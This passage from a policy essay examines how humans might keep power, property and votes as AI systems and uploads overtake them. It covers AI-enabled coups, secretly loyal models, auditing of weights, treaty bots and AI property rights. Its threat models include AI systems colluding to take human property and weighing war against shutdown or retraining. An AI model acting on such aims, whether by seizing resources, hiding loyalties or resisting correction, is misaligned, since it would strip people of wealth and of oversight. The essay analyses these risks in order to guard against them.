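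Trammell and Patel disagree with Millidge largely about who will own future entrepreneurs. Industrialists overtook landowners because they could keep their profits. Trammell and Patel assume that future entrepreneurs will be "pieces of capital", so their profits will go to existing owners. Millidge assumes that some AI systems will trade and save for themselves. Whether the law lets AI systems own property could therefore affect human wealth more than how well humans invest.

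Even in Trammell and Patel's scenario, most people would not be protected, because they own very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no shares. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Much of what poorer families own is housing, which would produce nothing an automated economy needed, and a family that spent its inheritance could never earn it back.

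Trammell and Patel would therefore tax capital heavily, preferably worldwide, since owners can move new investment to wherever taxes are lowest. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that this could reduce investment and so lower wages, which would hurt workers for as long as they are still useful. Albrecht also thinks Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case. For labour's share of income to fall to zero, machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to stay profitable however much of it there was. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because AI hardware loses its value sooner. Capital's share might rise from about 35 percent to 70 percent and stop there. Workers could then still strike, which would preserve some of the power that made elites concede the vote.

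Property can also change hands without theft when one country owns the AI that another depends on. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a foreign AI company that earns fees in Britain and spends them on British shares, eventually owning about 70 percent of the country's capital. A 10 percent levy on its digital services cuts that share to about 50 percent, and the most effective policy tested cuts it to about 40 percent. These figures come from a model, but they suggest that ordinary taxes could slow the transfer of ownership if a government adopted them early enough.

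### Would the strong respect property at all?

Both sides of that debate assume that property rights survive. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it unwise to expect today's property claims to last into an age of superintelligence. If AI systems could own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, and perhaps to agree among themselves to take the rest while respecting each other's property.

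Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would have good reason not to take humans' property, even if human work were worthless, because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards and people would stop investing. This is also the main reason the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion, though they easily could. When the Bolsheviks abolished private trade and nationalised industry after 1917, production collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

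The Bolsheviks, however, attacked property in general. A stronger group can also take property from outsiders while protecting its own members' property. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white residents by lottery, and white residents' confidence in their own titles did not collapse. Owners' confidence depends on whether they think their own property could be taken next. White Georgians had little reason to think so, because everyone could see who counted as Cherokee. The line between humans and AI would be at least as clear.

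Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI dominates or if AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly. It works best if AI systems enter the economy gradually and many organisations include both humans and AI. Assadi points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far more sophisticated than he is. But a government stronger than Amazon protects them both.

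### Differences in intelligence and speed

In all these cases both sides were human. The stronger side had better weapons, more wealth or better organisation, but its members were no more intelligent and lived at the same speed as the weaker side. Even so, if guns, numbers and railways were enough to make a treaty worthless within ten years, a large gap in intelligence would hardly make treaties safer.

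Threats would probably work less well against a far more intelligent side, which might judge the danger accurately and concede nothing to a revolt that would fail. The British elite, by contrast, conceded reform partly because it could not tell whether the riots would grow into a revolution. Similarly, Denmark and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms in 1848 after revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

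Trammell and Patel, like Dearnaley, think that people whose work nobody needed might keep some power through their ability to do damage, for example by engineering a virus. But they note that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support. Mowshowitz expects the human share of useful force to fall to zero along with the human share of capital. An engineered virus would also be a poor threat against machines, since it would kill only people.

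Legal remedies would feel slower to minds that run faster than human ones. For an upload that runs 260 times as fast as a person, as in Hanson's example, a two-year court case would last 520 years. At that speed, a period as long as the 96 years between Britain's first reform act and equal votes for women would pass in less than five months of human time. Fast minds could therefore go through a long moral improvement or decline before a human legislature next met.

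Rules that the stronger side follows on principle depend less on the weaker side's strength than other protections do, so they may best survive a gap in ability. Nobody knows whether they would survive if the two sides were different kinds of being. British abolitionists won support with a picture of a kneeling man in chains who asked, "Am I not a man and a brother?" An upload could accept that appeal from a human, but an AI would need some other reason to care.

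## Ways to manage a lasting imbalance of power

If AI systems or uploads have no reason to fear ordinary people and no sympathy for them, something else will have to make them keep their promises. Proposals for managing a lasting imbalance address different causes of conflict. Some would slow the shift in power so that it frightens fewer people, or prevent a small group from controlling the new technology alone. Others would share the wealth, adapt voting to minds that can copy themselves, or make each side depend on the other. Any of these could fail once the stronger side can break the rules without losing anything.

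### Slowing the shift

In the commitment model, a loss of power that caused a fight when it happened in one step could happen peacefully if spread over six years. Slowing AI development might therefore prevent a conflict, and would also give people more time to write rules while they can still enforce them.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures of this kind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building ever better successors faster than people can understand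 the results.

The training delay will probably slow progress very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if it lasted for the whole period when AI is speeding up its own development. The table gives the group's median estimates for that wait and for the longer one Amodei wants the law to require.

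| Length of wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The delay figures are model estimates and very uncertain.

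The delay still had some value, because Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. But critics think much more is necessary. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

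In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead.

That lead is short. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. He therefore calls six weeks a very substantial delay. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the pause slows dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic also loses only a few days of its lead. A delay long enough to matter would be much harder for one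 company to bear alone.

For now, Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait voluntarily, and it has had shareholders to satisfy since its stock market debut in November. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices because the best recruits prefer companies that have them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Anthropic has let the evaluator METR monitor its work, which Amodei compared to banking supervision. Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties. Amodei now also wants legislation, including government power to block dangerous training and internal use.

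A law would need a way to detect cheating. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, each time it saves a new version for use. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests until the waiting period ended. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Developers who wrongly claimed that a model was exempt could face penalties. The fingerprint would prove which version the developer had on a given day but not what its staff did with it, so the auditor would also need access to the developer's computers.

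This version of the rule is broader than Anthropic's, which covers only research on making AI more capable. Anthropic could still use a new model for other work during the 14 days. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. That may reduce misuse, but it makes everyone else wait longer for access while the developer keeps its own. A rule meant to limit private advantage should therefore restrict internal use at least as strictly as public release.

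### Preventing sole control

Even a slow shift could leave one person or company in charge of everyone else. Coup leaders have always needed help from people who can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for such help by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

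A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only their leader. An engineer could secretly train a model to serve one person while it seems to serve everyone, and the model might pass this loyalty on to later models it helps build. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a takeover.

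Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before such systems exist. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gave the order, and outside auditors would test them for secret loyalties. Developers would also publish what their models could do and share strong capabilities with several parties, so that no one had sole access. Armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, would likewise allow an AI army or police force to be built only if several groups in society jointly controlled it.

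Joint control works well only if the groups sharing it are independent. Suppose five institutions each hold a key to an AI army, any three of them can give it orders, and a plotter has a 10 percent chance of winning over each one. If those chances are independent, the plotter has less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least three keys. But if all five rely on advice from the same AI model, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model is secretly loyal to the plotter, the plotter's chance could be close to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why using several AI suppliers and checking models for secret loyalties matter as much as the number of keys.

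Powerful people might accept such limits now because none of them knows who would win. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that most people would much rather be sure of running their own life than have a 10 percent chance of running ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of running none. They would have less reason to accept limits once someone pulled ahead, so the limits would have to be working by then.

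Dispersing a dangerous capability also gives more people the chance to misuse it. If a future invention made it easy to destroy humanity, Bostrom and colleagues think preventing this might require a single authority over the whole world, or intensive global surveillance. A government with that much power would be an extremely attractive target for a coup. Dispersal would also do little against AI systems that had their own aims and cooperated with each other, whichever institutions controlled them.

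### Sharing the gains

Even people with no control over AI would have less reason to fight if they knew they would share in its benefits. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, she bears that risk as much as its makers do, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well.

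Bostrom and colleagues derive three aims for dividing the gains. Everyone alive during the transition should benefit. Society should satisfy many different values once doing so takes only a tiny part of its resources. And the transition should not suddenly make the distribution of wealth and power far more unequal, or reshuffle it at random. The last aim mostly protects people who already have something to lose. A random reshuffle would on average help the poor, but they note that people who want to help the poor usually prefer less inequality to having a few poor people change places with the rich.

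Economic growth could make it cheap to provide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 percent of output would be enough to give every person on Earth $40,000 a year at 2018 population levels. That is about six doublings, which would take around 210 years if output per person kept doubling about every 35 years, as it did over the past century. Hanson expects the economy to double every year or even every month once machines can do all human work. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

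Shulman and Bostrom propose a bargain between humans and super-beneficiaries. Humans could keep everything, super-beneficiaries could take everything, or super-beneficiaries could get 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. For somebody who wants the greatest total well-being, the third outcome is almost exactly as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. Each side would therefore give up little to avoid the risk of losing everything.

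How good the bargain is for humans depends on how much the economy grows. The table shows what different shares of output would be worth, in multiples of today's whole economy.

| Growth in total output | Humans get 0.01% | Humans get 1% | Humans get 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000-fold | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

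After 1,000-fold growth, a 1 percent share of output would be worth ten times everything the world produces now. But a 0.01 percent share would be worth only a tenth of what the world produces now, and many people could starve. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a far richer future, in which 0.01 percent would be ample. A bargain that began while the economy was still small would need a minimum payment as well as a percentage. Guaranteeing humans an income equal to today's world output would take all production at the start, but only 0.1 percent after 1,000-fold growth.

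Money might also buy less of what humans need. If digital minds bid up the price of land and energy until food and housing cost 20 times as much, humans with 10 times as much money could afford only half as much of each as before. A safer bargain would give humans some farmland, water and energy directly.

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everybody should get at least a fantastically good life, and that each person should have at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. For eight billion people, that comes to about 0.0008 percent of the total. They also find a larger share plausible, such as 10 percent of all resources and wealth for existing humans together, but they think the case for it is weaker.

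### Who would guarantee the bargain?

The bargain itself would not stop the stronger side from taking back the humans' share. If humans had 1 percent of output, they could spend some of it on defence, but the other side would have 99 times as much to spend. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that keeping either side from trampling the other later is harder than describing a good division.

One of Shulman and Bostrom's suggestions is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the bargain and will pass that wish on to their successors. This would work from inside the stronger group, like the second of Dearnaley's three responses, which changes the ethics of the strong. It also sounds manipulative, because most people would object if parents engineered their children to be loyal to an older generation. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a digital mind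 some preferences, and that there is no natural default they could leave in place. They add that a mild wish to respect humans need not cause the inner conflict that an engineered child might suffer.

That is a reasonable answer to the moral objection, but the practical problem is much harder. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to give a superintelligence reliable aims. If they tried and failed, they might not find out until the digital minds were strong enough to break the bargain.

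Bostrom and Shulman also propose "treaty bots", AI systems that the two sides would build to enforce an agreement between them. Exact copies of such a system would keep the same values, so they could avoid the drift between generations that makes Caplan's calculation alarming. It would be hard to get both sides to trust the bot. They could build it together and make its workings clear to both, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it, but this fails if the less capable side can't build a good enough bot.

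Both methods would probably fail against a superintelligence. Humans could not design a bot able to catch it cheating, and if it helped with the design, they could not rule out a hidden flaw. So treaty bots could best protect humans if both sides built them while the two sides were still fairly close in ability. But Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making too many permanent choices early, since the same technology could enforce a tyranny forever. If later generations can amend the bargain, the stronger side may be able to repeal it, and if they can't, any mistakes in it are permanent.

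### Votes and incomes for minds that can copy themselves

Democracy could fail to protect people with less power even if everyone obeyed its laws, because anyone able to copy uploads could manufacture voters if each copy had a vote. If 100 million people voted in an election and 40 million of them supported a candidate, just over 20 million copies of a loyal upload would be enough for that candidate to win. At $40,000 an hour each, the middle estimate in the LessWrong analysis of emulation, running the copies for one hour would cost about $800 billion, and there would not be enough chips. If the cost fell to $1 an hour each, the total would be about $20 million.

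Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the voting rule or regulate the creation of minds. They and Dearnaley both suggest changing the rule so that all copies of a person share one vote.

Splitting one vote among an upload and its copies is fair on the day of copying but gets less fair as the copies grow apart. If an upload makes 999 copies, each of the thousand has a thousandth of a vote. Fifty years later they may have different jobs, friends and politics, but each will still have a thousandth. Human parents don't lose part of their vote when their children turn 18. A government could instead limit copying to about the rate at which humans have children and give every copy a full vote, but uploads would lose much of the economic benefit of copying.

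Vote-sharing also depends on knowing who is a copy of whom. A company could train a million slightly different AI systems from scratch, with no original person whose vote they could share. Giving each system a full vote might let the company control the election, while making them all share one vote would leave each with almost no say. It may be better to decide how many digital voters to allow before anyone creates them.

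Copying could also quickly exhaust an equal basic income. A population of 1,000 digital minds that doubled every month would exceed four million after a year. For humans, limits on reproduction might become necessary only in the very long run, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that digital minds would make them necessary almost at once.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators could post a bond before making a new mind, to prove that they can support it. Suppose a digital mind needs $100 a year to live and safe investments earn 2 percent above inflation. A bond of $5,000 would support it indefinitely. This would protect the public budget, but it would not solve the voting problem, because somebody with $5 million could still create 1,000 minds. The bond could also prove too small. If energy was the mind's only expense and the price of energy tripled, the bond would cover only a third of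 its needs.

Existing digital minds would have a selfish reason to support these rules, because mass copying would dilute their votes and incomes too. An upload competing with a million newcomers who work for less could be as badly off as a human. This self-interest is probably the best reason to expect the stronger side to comply, but it would protect humans only if the rules limited all copying. The first digital minds might prefer a rule that banned newcomers and took away human votes.

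Governments would have trouble enforcing any of this, since hiding a computer is easier than hiding a child. Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to be able to monitor every computer powerful enough to run a digital mind, including private ones. To protect privacy, an AI inspector could look for crimes, report whether it had found any, and then delete its memories. Its code could be public so that anyone could check it. But anyone who secretly gained control of the inspectors could spy on everybody, which would make a coup easier.

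Punishment might not deter copies either. A copy that cared only about its clan's goals might not mind being deleted if thousands of other copies survived. Bostrom and Shulman suggest punishing the group by frustrating its goals, or punishing whoever created the copies. These penalties could deter a company from making disposable copies to commit crimes, but they could also hurt copies that had done nothing wrong.

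### Making peace pay

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want AI systems to have their own economic reasons to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that humans and AI systems with different goals are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would be better off at peace but neither can trust the other. Humans can shut down or retrain an AI system at any time and take whatever it has made, so it has little to lose by attacking. Humans know this, so they have reason to strike first.

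Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a legal right not to suffer needless harm, such as some animals have, would change little. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damaged their interests. Many small trades would then give each side a steady income that it would lose by attacking. An AI system that helped a hospital for a year could keep its pay and spend it on its own projects, so a war would destroy something it valued.

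A simple model shows how long this could last. Suppose humans and AI systems together produce 100 units a year. Suppose also that AI systems would certainly win a war and then produce everything alone, but that the war would permanently destroy part of their capacity. The table shows the most that humans can receive each year before AI systems would do better by fighting.

| What AI systems could produce without humans | War destroys 20% of capacity | War destroys 1% of capacity |
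|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 60 | 50.5 |
| 90 units | 28 | 10.9 |
| 100 units | 20 | 1 |

While humans do half the work, trade protects them even if a war would do hardly any damage. When human work adds nothing, only the damage from war protects them, and if that is small they can count on just 1 unit. The numbers are invented, but the result is a serious problem for the proposal, because it offers the least protection when AI systems no longer need people, which is the future that worries people most. The proposal complements Hanson's plan to integrate uploads into human society, since both rely on the stronger side having something to lose.

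Salib and Goldstein's proposal could still help during the early years, when an AI system that perceived a threat might do great harm but could not yet run the economy alone. Humans would also have to honour the agreement, because an AI system would have little reason to rely on property rights that a government could cancel whenever it felt threatened.

Lawyers have raised a different objection. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, accepts that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, as they do with companies, but argues that none should do so now. If a driverless car were its own legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Letting AI systems own property would partly solve this problem, because they could pay damages, but manufacturers could deliberately keep them poor. Chesterman prefers strict oversight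 duties and a requirement to set money aside for potential harm. Lawmakers could impose both even if they gave AI systems some rights.

Property rights for AI systems could also make humans lose influence faster. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 percent a year while human wealth grows by 5 percent. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 34 years and 90 percent after about 51. They could gain this wealth without theft and spend it on lobbying, weapons and copies of themselves. Humans who saw this coming might fight early, causing the conflict that the rights were meant to prevent.

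A tax on AI-owned wealth could slow the change. In this example, an annual rate of 12.5 percent would stop the AI-owned share from growing. Humans would have to introduce the tax while they could still collect it, and AI systems would have to believe that it was not the first step towards taking everything they owned.
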